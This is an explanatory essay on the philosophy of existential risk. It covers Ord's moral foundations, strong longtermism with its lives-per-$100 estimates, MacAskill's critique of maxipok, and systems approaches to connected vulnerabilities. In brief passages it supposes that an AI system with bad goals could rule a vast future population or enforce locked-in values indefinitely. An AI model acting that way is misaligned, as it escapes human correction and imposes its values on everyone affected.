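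Ord also differs from Bostrom in tone, opening with a Soviet submarine near Cuba on 27 October 1962, whereas Bostrom's 2002 list began with self-replicating robots. American ships were dropping warning charges around the submarine, the temperature on board was at least 45°C, and the captain had ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. On the flotilla's other three submarines, the political officer's consent would have been enough to fire it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard this one, and he refused. Ord takes the story to show that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that human action causes the greatest risks and can reduce them.

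Ord's main addition to Bostrom's case is a set of five "moral foundations". *Ethics of existential risk*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as the future, the present, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance. Bostrom's reason is the first, the future lives and achievements that would never come about. The other four don't require caring about how many people might one day exist.

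The present is the most ordinary of the four grounds for concern. Extinction would kill the eight billion people alive today, so lowering its probability by one in a thousand would save eight million lives in expectation. A government can see the value of that without any theory about future generations. The past matters because extinction would destroy every language, poem and tradition that earlier people left us. Ord thinks we owe it to them to preserve this inheritance and pass it on.

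Ord's third additional reason applies to humanity the virtues we admire in a person, such as prudence and patience. A civilisation that risks its whole future for the sake of one generation lacks both, even if it survives. His last reason is that we may be the only intelligent life in the universe. If we are, our extinction would leave a universe in which nobody understands anything or can act for moral reasons.

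These reasons make it much harder to dismiss concern about extinction as peculiar to utilitarians. They were not entirely new, since Bostrom had already appealed to loyalty to a shared human project. They also give weaker support to putting existential risk first. Someone who wants to honour the dead also has reason to save a dying language this year, and someone who cares about people alive now has to compare the eight million expected lives with what the same effort would do against malaria. Bostrom thought in 2003 that, if only existing people mattered, it would be hard to say which should come first.

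The five reasons also differ in which catastrophes they cover. Civilisation might level off in three hundred years and remain comfortable and unambitious until the Earth became uninhabitable. Nobody alive today would be harmed, our ancestors' poems would survive, and the universe would still contain minds. Only the argument from the future implies that this would be a disaster comparable to extinction. So Ord has a broad moral basis for preventing extinction but a much narrower one for protecting everything he includes in "potential".

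### Existential security and the long reflection

Ord proposes a three-phase strategy for humanity. We first reach *existential security*, a state "where existential risk is low and stays low". We then undertake the *long reflection*, and finally set about achieving our potential.

*What is existential security*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes Ord's chapter at length, includes his reasons for thinking that a low level of risk isn't enough by itself. If the risk were 1 per cent a century and stayed there, we would last another hundred centuries on average. That is ten thousand years, or only a twentieth of the time *Homo sapiens* has already survived. But suppose that we cut the risk by a tenth in each successive century, so that it goes 1 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on. The whole endless series adds up to only 10 per cent, and the chance of surviving every century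 is

99% × 99.1% × 99.19% × … ≈ 90.46%.

Ord therefore thinks of humanity as having a "risk budget" for its entire future, which each generation must use sparingly because nobody can replenish it. The post adds that the annual risk needn't keep falling if it starts low enough. At one in a hundred trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years is only about 1 per cent.

Ord thinks that continually reducing existential risk could take the same effort each century, or less. An institution that investigates new technologies protects later generations as well as the one that founds it, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous inventions to discover. Without something like existential security, the enormous future Bostrom describes is very unlikely to arrive, however carefully we get through this century.

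During the long reflection, humanity would be safe and in no hurry, and could spend as long as it needed on the question of which future is best. Ord doesn't imagine that everyone would become a moral philosopher, or that all other activity would stop until the philosophers had finished. He wants people to be reasonably confident about where they are going before they take any step they can't reverse, such as redesigning human nature. Bostrom had wanted to keep our descendants' options open for much the same reason, and Ord turned the idea into a stage of history. (Critics have objected that the plan is circular.)

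### Strong longtermism

Bostrom had shown what follows if total utilitarianism is true. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) set out to reach a similar conclusion from much weaker assumptions and to state it precisely, as one claim about value and another about duty.

The claim about value, *axiological strong longtermism*, has two parts. First, in the most important decisions that people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. Second, every such option does far more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts "a surprisingly long time" from now, say a century. The decisions they have in mind are those of a society or a philanthropist who can spend money on any cause, and of a person choosing a career. They claim that we can do many times more for later people than for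 people now, but not that what we can do now is small or that the far future should settle every decision.

To show this, they compare spending on the far future with spending on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or about 0.025 lives per $100. The claim holds if $100 spent on the far future can do much better than that and does no harm in the near future.

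They also need an estimate of how many people will live in the future, and their main one is 10²⁴. They regard it as cautious, because even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected total. Since many readers won't want a conclusion that depends on settling the galaxy, they also give a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which assumes ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years, without space settlement or digital minds.

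Their example with the best evidence concerns asteroids more than ten kilometres across, most of which astronomers have already found. The calculation for finding the rest goes as follows:

- The chance that one will hit the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million.
- They assume that a collision would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, which makes the chance of extinction 1 in 15 billion.
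- They assume that advance warning would reduce this by a twentieth, through deflection or stores of food. The reduction is then 1 in 300 billion.
- Finding nearly all the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion, or 12 million times $100. So each $100 reduces the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3.6 × 10¹⁸.
- With 10²⁴ future people, that is worth about 280,000 lives, which they round to 300,000.

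They make similar calculations for pandemics and artificial intelligence. For pandemics, they assume that $250 billion spent on health systems would reduce a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction by one per cent. For AI, they assume that there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent it in one case out of a hundred.

| Lives saved for each $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
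|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the first two estimates, everything in the table beats bednets, though on the low estimate asteroids do so by only about twelve to one. On the restricted estimate, only AI still beats bednets, while pandemics are slightly worse and asteroids are nearly a thousand times worse. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument succeeds even on the restricted estimate. It does, but only because of the AI row, for which they admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence". They rely on surveys, such as one of 352 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent, and on their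 own judgement about what a billion dollars would achieve.

Their AI figure could be four thousand times too high and still match the figure for bednets. They say a sceptic would have to believe that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001 per cent, and that spending a billion dollars would reduce that chance by only 0.001 per cent in relative terms. They find this combination unreasonable, but they say the question is contentious and call for more research on it.

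The numbers also describe what *additional* money would do at a time when few people were working on these problems. In 2020 the one major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill say this neglect is crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure strong longtermism would be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

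### How much of utilitarianism the argument needs

The calculations assume that we should maximise the expected sum of well-being. Greaves and MacAskill relax parts of this assumption to see whether the results change.

They think the case gets stronger if we are averse to risk, because these projects are ways of avoiding very bad outcomes. Much the same is true if we give extra weight to people who are badly off.

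The case is harder to make if creating happy people isn't good in itself, so that nobody is worse off if humanity dies out painlessly. On this view, preventing extinction for the sake of later generations may have little or no value. Greaves and MacAskill grant this and return to the example of AI. An AI system with bad goals, or a dictator who used AI to make his rule permanent, might govern an enormous population for as long as civilisation lasts. Those people will exist anyway, so sparing them a tyranny is good even if creating people isn't.

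The same reply works against pessimists who expect more misery than happiness in the future. Although they have no reason to prolong civilisation, they have reason to make a long civilisation less miserable.

The argument relies more heavily on other assumptions. It fails if well-being counts for less simply because it comes later. At a discount of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today. Most moral philosophers, and many economists, reject such discounting. The argument may also require acting on very small chances of very large benefits, and Greaves and MacAskill list this "fanaticism" among its weakest points.

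Ord and MacAskill do widen the moral basis, but their case supports fewer projects as that basis widens. If we assume total utilitarianism and a large future, it supports work on asteroids, pandemics and AI. Without the view that extra happy lives are good, it mainly supports attempts to influence who or what will rule a future that is coming anyway. AI is their only worked example of such an attempt, and also their only example that succeeds on the restricted estimate.

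### From value to duty

An act can be better than the alternatives without being a duty. Giving away nearly all my income might produce the best results, but most people don't think I am obliged to do it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore argue separately for *deontic strong longtermism*, which says that in the most important decisions we *ought* to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and that brings much larger benefits then than in the near future.

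Their first premise is that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the choice breaks no serious moral rule, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. The second is that our most important decisions meet these conditions. For instance, someone choosing a charity for this year's donation wrongs no one and loses nothing by picking one that reduces existential risk.

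The first premise allows for absolute prohibitions, so torture might always be wrong, whatever the stakes. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that a good long-term result could justify atrocities, partly because rules against atrocities are close to absolute and partly because there is nearly always a less terrible way to get the same result. In their example, the French Revolution, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

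In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the idea behind the first premise. He states it as the principle that when the stakes are high, other moral considerations tend to be insignificant and we should simply do what is best. The premise in the 2021 paper is more cautious, applying only where those other considerations are already weak. But his second objection applies to both versions. Almost anything we do to change the distant future also changes which people will be born. If we choose a worse policy, the people who live under it can't complain that we harmed them, because they would never have existed under the better one. Mogensen thinks this difficulty, known as the non-identity problem, may break the link between what would be best and what we owe to anyone.

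Greaves and MacAskill reply by pointing to climate change. Most of its expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and every climate policy changes who they will be. If the non-identity problem cancelled our duties to these people, their welfare would give us no duty to reduce emissions, which Greaves and MacAskill say is clearly wrong. The reply is strong against anyone who thinks we have *no* duties to future people. But someone could still hold that such duties exist and don't grow in proportion to the number of people, in which case 10²⁴ future people would not automatically outweigh everybody alive today.

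### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends longtermism without calling it "strong". It also discusses at length how to improve the future if humanity survives, a topic that was marginal in Bostrom's papers.

MacAskill compares long-term effects by multiplying three quantities. *Significance* is how much better or worse a change makes the world while it lasts. *Persistence* is how long it lasts. *Contingency* is how far it depends on what we do, so a change that would soon have happened anyway counts for little. Suppose a new law makes the world 10 units better each year, lasts for 20 years and would never have passed without its supporters. Its value is 10 × 20 × 1 = 200. A change in moral attitudes might be worth only 2 units a year but last for a thousand years. Even if it would have been in place anyway for 70 per cent of that time,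 its value is 2 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 600.

MacAskill's main historical case is the abolition of slavery. It was hugely significant and has lasted, so the question is how contingent it was. If industrialisation would have ended slavery within a few decades anyway, the abolitionists only brought the date forward. Drawing on the work of the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, MacAskill thinks that abolition was far from inevitable, and that a world with modern technology and widespread slavery was a real possibility. Historians disagree about this, and no experiment can settle it. Contingency is harder to measure than significance or persistence, but it greatly affects the estimate of an event's long-term value.

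*Value lock-in*, the extreme case of persistence, occurs when one set of values becomes dominant and stays so for an extremely long time. In ancient China many schools of thought competed for influence until the Han dynasty adopted Confucianism, which remained the state's leading doctrine for most of the next two thousand years. It eventually lost that position because rulers die and ideas drift. MacAskill fears that advanced AI would remove both causes of change, since software can copy itself exactly and enforce the same rules forever. He compares society today to molten glass, which we can still shape but which may soon set.

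In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill distinguishes two ways of helping future generations. We can make sure that they exist, by preventing extinction, permanent collapse or stagnation. Or we can change the trajectory of civilisation so that their lives go better, above all by improving the values that might become fixed. MacAskill also argues that it is good to create happy people, but the second kind of work doesn't depend on that argument.

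### From survival to flourishing

Three years later, MacAskill concluded that the second kind of work had been neglected. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of a series published by Forethought, MacAskill (2025) describes the prevailing approach as trying to avoid futures with roughly zero value. He proposes to explore how to make good futures better instead.

In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the expected value of the future as S × F, where S (*surviving*) is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century and F (*flourishing*) is the expected value of the future if we do. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill says he holds something close to the view that our chance of survival is above 80 per cent and that the future, if we survive, would be less than 10 per cent as good as the best we could feasibly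 achieve.

If the chance of survival is 0.8 and the expected value of the future given survival is 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the best feasible future, then the overall expected value of the future is 0.08. Removing every risk to survival but changing nothing else would raise it to 0.10. Leaving the risks unchanged but making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 0.80. The second improvement would add thirty-six times as much expected value as the first.

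Nobody knows how to make either improvement in full. MacAskill thinks that flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably the harder one to make progress on, and concludes that the two are "in the same ballpark of priority". *Better Futures* (2025), Forethought's introduction to the series, describes the approach as complementary to preventing catastrophe. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a newsletter post announcing the essays, MacAskill goes a little further and says that maybe flourishing should be the main focus.

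MacAskill's argument depends heavily on the figure of 10 per cent. Most people would describe a wonderful future as one with peace, freedom, good health and a thriving natural world, and would be surprised to hear that it had missed nine tenths of what was possible. The figure makes sense if value keeps growing with the resources people use well, because a happy Earth would then have only a tiny fraction of the value of ten thousand billion billion happy solar systems. MacAskill no longer needs the premise that extinction is astronomically bad, but he still has to make a demanding assumption about what is valuable to claim that an ordinary good future lacks so much. This gives some support to Cremer and Kemp, who put his work in the same tradition as Bostrom's.

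### The case against maxipok

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

In its central example, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they will do so this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent worse at all future times. Under maxipok, we should create the government. But if a future without it would be worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it.

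MacAskill and Assadi have a formula that separates the two effects. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with a small *b* for the baseline and a small *x* for the action we are considering. The change in expected value is then

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. For the world government they are (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a net loss of 4. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the first term.

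This is harmless if the second term is always small. Bostrom had written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call the first possibility *Dichotomy* and consider three reasons for believing it.

The first is that any reasonably good civilisation may be drawn towards the best one over time. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments.

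Another possibility is that value has a low upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come close to. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell ten times the size seems far worse. If the best outcome is only modestly good and the worst is extremely bad, even a tiny chance of the worst makes the expected value of survival negative. We might then have a reason to promote extinction, which a defender of maxipok would not want.

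The last reason is that the best use of matter and energy may be thousands of times better than nearly any other, so a future not devoted to it would be almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that different groups might control different parts of space. If one group used half of the available resources in the best way and the others wasted theirs, the future would have about half of its possible value, and a small change in the first group's share would change the total value only slightly.

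MacAskill and Assadi also argue against another possible defence of maxipok, that the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe will fade in time. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might also keep them permanently. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to work on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Their examples include the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for dividing up space.

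MacAskill still uses Bostrom's definition of existential risk, agrees that an impartial altruist should give great weight to the very long term, and says that reducing existential risk remains important. But he denies that it should be, as Bostrom put it in 2003, "priority number one, two, three and four" for such a person. He gives comparable priority to improvements too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe, and he would sometimes accept a higher risk of extinction to get them.

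Bostrom may not have held quite the view that MacAskill rejects. In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, the Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, one reader points out that Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb, which we should judge by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules, so a single failure doesn't refute it. The same reader suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy: *most* of the things that could become locked in and lead us away from the best futures would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, which maxipok already covers.

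That is probably too generous to Bostrom, who sometimes wrote as though maxipok should guide nearly everything an impartial altruist does. Another comment on the summary raises a practical difficulty for MacAskill. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which procedure for choosing values, should shape everything that comes afterwards.

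## The systems case: how disasters arise from connected weaknesses

Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill usually begin their discussions of risk with a particular danger, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus, while researchers who take a systems approach begin with the society it would strike. These researchers ask why one society recovers from a shock that ruins another, and they often find that several weaknesses combined to cause the ruin. Many of them have worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

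### How a hazard becomes a disaster

An earthquake that kills nobody in an empty desert might kill a few people in a city of well-built houses and tens of thousands in a city of badly built ones. Disaster researchers therefore separate the hazard (the earthquake) from the vulnerability (the bad buildings) and the exposure (the people living near the fault). Nobody can prevent the earthquake, but a government can enforce building codes or discourage people from settling there.

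Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first came out in 2018, apply this division to the end of humanity. They write it as

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". They don't give units for the three quantities in their formula, so nobody can use it to calculate a probability. The formula is still useful because it shows that reducing any of the three lowers the risk, and that the risk vanishes if any of them is zero.

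People's responses to a danger can make it worse. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes the world price even higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses much the same three-part scheme for climate risk, therefore also considers the risks that human responses create.

Volcanoes show how the scheme can change a ranking. A good deal of the world's vital infrastructure stands close to volcanoes. The volcanologist Lara Mani argued in 2021, with Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole, that an eruption in one of these places could do damage around the world even if it were much smaller than a super-eruption. RAND (2024), in a report connected with America's Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, summarised six threats one by one and chose supervolcanoes for its volcanic entry. That is a natural choice if we rank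 eruptions by size, since a super-eruption throws out about a thousand cubic kilometres of ash and rock.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 5,000 chance of a super-eruption this century and that half of all super-eruptions would bring down civilisation. The risk of collapse is then 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 5 chance of a moderate eruption beside a vital shipping route, and that one such eruption in a thousand would set off a chain of failures ending in collapse. That risk is twice as large, at 1 in 5,000. We can't stop either eruption, but we can reduce the second risk by opening another shipping route. If that made collapse ten times less likely after a moderate eruption, the risk would fall to 1 in 50,000.

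The example depends on the figure of one in a thousand, and nobody has seen enough such chains to estimate it. It still shows that the size of a hazard is a poor guide to the size of a risk. In *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a Cambridge introduction to the field, Mani and two other scientists argue that the risk from natural disasters is growing because human society is becoming larger and more complex. That could be true even if volcanoes erupt no more often than before.

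### Limits for nature and limits for people

Earth scientists have proposed *planetary boundaries*, which are limits on things like carbon dioxide in the air or fertiliser in the water. Crossing them might shift the planet into a state that people would find unacceptable. According to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, researchers on planetary boundaries and researchers on global catastrophic risk tend not to engage with each other's work.

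Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, tried to join the two paradigms. They thought both groups were vague about harm. The earth scientists set limits for nature without working out what would happen to people if we crossed them, while the catastrophe researchers cared about people but didn't say how large a loss would count as a catastrophe.

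Baum and Handoh's framework begins by distinguishing a threshold, where a system tips over, from a boundary, a limit set short of the threshold for safety. *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum 2014) gives the example of a proposal to keep carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million so that the ice sheets don't collapse. Nobody knows whether 350 is low enough, because nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Baum and Handoh therefore want society to decide first what chance of crossing the threshold it will accept, and then calculate the boundary from that.

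Suppose scientists think a lake will lose its fish once phosphorus reaches a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 tonnes a year, with every level in that range equally likely. If the people who live there will accept a 5 per cent chance of losing the fish, the boundary is 105 tonnes. If they will accept 20 per cent, it is 120 tonnes. To set the boundary, the people who bear the risk have to choose that percentage, using the range that scientists estimate.

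Baum and Handoh also give human society a threshold, and they ask whether crossing a threshold in nature would push society across its own. Their main example is again phosphorus, which runs off farmland into rivers and the sea, where it lowers the oxygen that fish need. In the worst case, most ocean life would die. Baum calls this a major environmental harm but thinks civilisation might get by without any seafood. He also says it probably can't happen for thousands of years.

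Someone compiling a list of hazards would have to decide whether "death of the oceans" belongs on it. In their framework, Baum and Handoh instead ask how the sea and human society are linked. In his short answer, Baum considers only the loss of food. Another link is the effect of losing fisheries on whether coastal countries stay at peace, which is outside a marine biologist's expertise.

*Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, published by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), combines the two ideas more simply. It describes four worlds, one for each combination of high or low catastrophic risk and crossed or uncrossed planetary boundaries. The UN's global targets escape harm only in the world where risk is low and the boundaries are uncrossed.

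### Boring apocalypses

Liu and colleagues say Bostrom's definition of existential risk seems to describe well enough the outcomes we should avoid. They object that most researchers consider too few of the ways those outcomes could come about. Their charge of narrowness is therefore about method, not Bostrom's values.

Liu and colleagues call the neglected routes to disaster "boring apocalypses". Past civilisations often declined slowly, from several causes at once, until a drought or raid that they would once have survived destroyed them. Liu and colleagues think a global civilisation could collapse in the same way, without any single event that would appear on a list of existential risks. They make an exception for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable. Well-organised hospitals wouldn't help in that case, and the only defence would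 be to prevent the experiment.

They sort vulnerabilities by how they come about:

- Some come from being the kind of animal we are. We need air, water and regular food, so a long winter can kill us.
- Some come from omission. We could build a defence against asteroids and haven't.
- Some come from negligence. Much of the world depends on a few staple crops, and one engineered disease could destroy them.
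- Some are intentional. The United States keeps its nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false, because it believes that this readiness deters an attack.

Liu and colleagues hope the list will bring lawyers and policy researchers into the field on equal terms with engineers and philosophers. Lawyers can't change our need for air, but they are used to dealing with negligence and intention. Liu and colleagues also point out that people sometimes choose to live with a danger. A plan for protecting humanity will fail if it assumes that people care only about staying alive. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the American government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remains unsafe, because people had reasons other than survival for wanting to go home.

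Liu and colleagues' strongest argument is that technical fixes can create a false sense of safety. Suppose governments pay for a worldwide system of vaccine production and then consider the pandemic problem solved. If people distrust the authorities too much to take the vaccines, or if the factories depend on a fragile power grid, the world is less safe than it looks. A simple technical fix can even do harm by giving politicians an excuse not to attempt anything harder.

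Their categories are less convincing than this argument. Their table lists badly aligned artificial intelligence as an *intentional* vulnerability, though hardly anyone would misalign a machine on purpose. It lists AI again among the indirect exposures, while most people would call it a hazard. They admit that the line between passive and active vulnerability is sometimes thin. The scheme works well as a checklist for finding neglected weaknesses, but two people could easily classify the same weakness differently.

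### Weaknesses that several disasters share

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, breaks each disaster into three parts: the *critical system* that fails, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the reason people did not prevent or contain it. A critical system is one that humanity needs to survive in its present form. For example, if a large asteroid hit the Earth because we had no way to deflect it, dust would spread through the atmosphere and block the sunlight, and the food supply would fail.

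Avin and colleagues compare eight scenarios and find that asteroid strikes, super-eruptions and nuclear war all threaten us in the same way, by blocking the sunlight that crops need. They conclude that ways of producing food without sunlight may deserve more attention than a specialist in any one of these hazards would give them.

Another example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each of the three disasters has a 1 per cent chance of happening this century, and that the famine after any of them would destroy civilisation half the time. Together they add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of collapse. Preventing every asteroid strike would remove 0.5 points. An emergency food supply that halved the chance of collapse after any of the three would remove 0.75 points, although it would prevent none of them.

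But the result changes if one of the hazards is much more likely than the others. If nuclear war had a 2.8 per cent chance and the other two hazards shared the remaining 0.2, efforts to prevent nuclear war would remove 1.4 percentage points of risk, while work on the food supply would still remove only 0.75. Avin and colleagues agree that a policy's relevance to several risks doesn't by itself make it a higher priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost matter too.

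To answer their question about prevention, Avin and colleagues draw on the social sciences. They treat the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as a smaller disaster with lessons for larger ones. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, so they had little incentive to be strict. Most lists of risks treat pandemics as a single item, but a pandemic that starts because nobody was monitoring sick animals needs a different remedy from one that starts with a laboratory leak. Avin and colleagues wanted to add these failures to their table of scenarios but found it hard, because each scenario splits into many.

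The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg take a similar approach in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, asking how a disaster starts, how it becomes global and how it reaches everyone. Each stage has its own layer of defence. We can prevent the disaster, respond before it spreads, or be resilient enough for some people to survive. If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same electricity grid, which itself fails one time in ten, the chance of losing all three is at least one in ten. Much of the systems case depends on the suspicion that our defences are less independent than they look.

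### Solar geoengineering interrupted by a pandemic

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by having aircraft spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This would hide the warming effect of greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the particles would soon fall out of the air and decades of hidden warming would arrive within a few years. Researchers call this *termination shock*. Liu and colleagues treat such a project as a vulnerability we would have built ourselves. Baum and two co-authors had already described the danger in their 2013 paper *Double catastrophe*, in which a collapse of society interrupts the spraying.

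A researcher who assesses hazards separately might estimate that climate change has a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that spraying would reduce this to 0.5 per cent. She might also conclude that a severe pandemic would kill hundreds of millions of people but that humanity would recover. She would then recommend the spraying and classify the pandemic as a global catastrophic risk, not an existential one.

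Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a pandemic or some other disaster grounds the aircraft for several years. The survivors, already short of farm workers and medicine, then face rapid warming as well. If the world never recovered from one in five of these double disasters, the spraying would add 5% × 1/5 = 1 percentage point of risk. The total risk with spraying would be 1.5 per cent, so the benefit would be a third of what she thought. If the chance of an interruption were 10 per cent, the total would be 2.5 per cent and the world would be safer without the spraying.

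The pandemic also ranks higher, because a disease that humanity could survive today might not be survivable in a world that depended on uninterrupted flights. There are new remedies to consider as well. Several countries could each keep aircraft and supplies, so that a disaster in one place didn't stop the programme. Governments could cut emissions as they sprayed, so that less warming would follow if they had to stop, and preparing for pandemics would become part of climate policy.

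The likelihood of termination shock depends on the other items on our researcher's list. She could add it as a separate item, as Avin and colleagues do in their eight scenarios, but to estimate its likelihood she would still have to check whether each of the others could stop the aircraft.

### The methods in use

In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to the British Parliament, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues at the Cambridge centre describe their *horizon scans*, in which a group of experts looks for early signs of trouble. The experts investigate a question, discuss it and give estimates, which the organisers combine. For fast-moving technologies, the centre chooses experts from varied backgrounds and uses a "red team" to think of dangers the others have missed. The centre also wants governments to strengthen systems that several disasters would damage, such as electricity and food.

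Bostrom and Ord also consult experts, but systems researchers ask experts to judge something different. An expert can give a probability of extinction without explaining how it would happen, and systems researchers most want that explanation.

Researchers can record the explanation in a *causal loop diagram*. They draw an arrow from one quantity to another and mark it with a plus sign if the two rise and fall together, or a minus sign if one rises as the other falls. Higher food prices lead to more export bans (plus), which raise prices further (plus), so the loop reinforces itself. Higher prices may also lead governments to release more grain from their reserves (plus), which lowers prices (minus), so this second loop limits the increase. The diagram shows that larger reserves would help, but not how large they need to be.

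Researchers study collapsed societies for evidence about which loops matter. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, Sabin Roman surveys models of past collapses. Some modellers blame external causes such as war or environmental disaster, while others blame internal ones such as economic inequality. Roman argues that even when something external triggered a collapse, we can't understand it without knowing what had made the society vulnerable. The cases are hard to interpret, though. Avin and colleagues cite Easter Island, where the inhabitants are supposed to have cut down too many palms and ruined their food supply, but many archaeologists now dispute that story. Past collapses were also regional, so we have no record of what happens when a global civilisation fails.

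Some of the work is closer to organised storytelling. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) applied a participatory method called ParEvo to the study of global risk itself. Participants wrote different stories about the field's future and then evaluated them. The paper concluded that the field needs ways to resolve conflicts. It also concluded that the field needs a clearer idea of how to tell whether it is making progress, which is an unusual admission for a research community to publish. An exercise like this can reveal possibilities that the participants had not considered, but it can't show which future is likely.

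### Agreement without a shared morality

*The Era of Global Risk* contains very little moral philosophy. Beard and colleagues note that philosophers have defended a duty to reduce extreme risks on several grounds, including utilitarian and social-contract ones. They then say that most people would want protection from these risks anyway, and discuss how to provide it.

Emergency food supplies and reliable power grids would help in an ordinary famine or storm as well as in an existential catastrophe. Liu and colleagues expect many measures against vulnerability to bring general benefits of this kind. People who care only about those alive today therefore have a reason to fund some of the same projects as people concerned with the far future.

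Suppose a government can afford either food reserves that would save a billion people in a global famine, or a refuge in which ten thousand people could outlast almost any disaster. Someone who counts only the people saved would choose the reserves, but anyone who shares Parfit's view of extinction has a strong reason to consider the refuge. To choose between them, the government has to decide how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors, and it can't learn that from a better model of the food system.

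### Can anyone rank the risks?

Critics of the systems approach usually complain that it is hard to quantify and doesn't show which risk is worst. Greaves and MacAskill could at least compare asteroids, pandemics and AI with bednets by lives saved per $100, but nobody has produced a comparable table for vulnerabilities.

Part of the answer is that the numbers in the existing tables are often no more reliable, as Greaves and MacAskill admitted about their figures for AI. An estimate that looks precise but leaves out the connections between disasters may also be worse than a rough one that includes them, as it was for the researcher who recommended spraying.

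A better answer is that the demand for a ranking of *risks* is partly confused. In the spraying example, an interruption added one percentage point of risk. If a pandemic caused the interruption, we could attribute that whole percentage point to either the pandemic or the spraying, since the catastrophe needed both. If we count it under both, the risks on our list add up to more than the total risk. In the afterword to *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard (2023) describes a shift from studying many separate risks to studying one risk with many connected "drivers".

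But funders still have to rank *remedies*. They can sensibly ask how much preparing for pandemics or opening a second shipping route would reduce the total risk, without first dividing that risk among its causes. Systems researchers have mostly not given numbers for this. The obstacle is a lack of evidence about how societies fail, not a disagreement about how to calculate, since the arithmetic on volcanoes and food needed only ordinary conditional probabilities, which anyone at Oxford would accept. Until that evidence exists, funders can find many new projects in the systems literature but little help in choosing among them.

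### What later work has added

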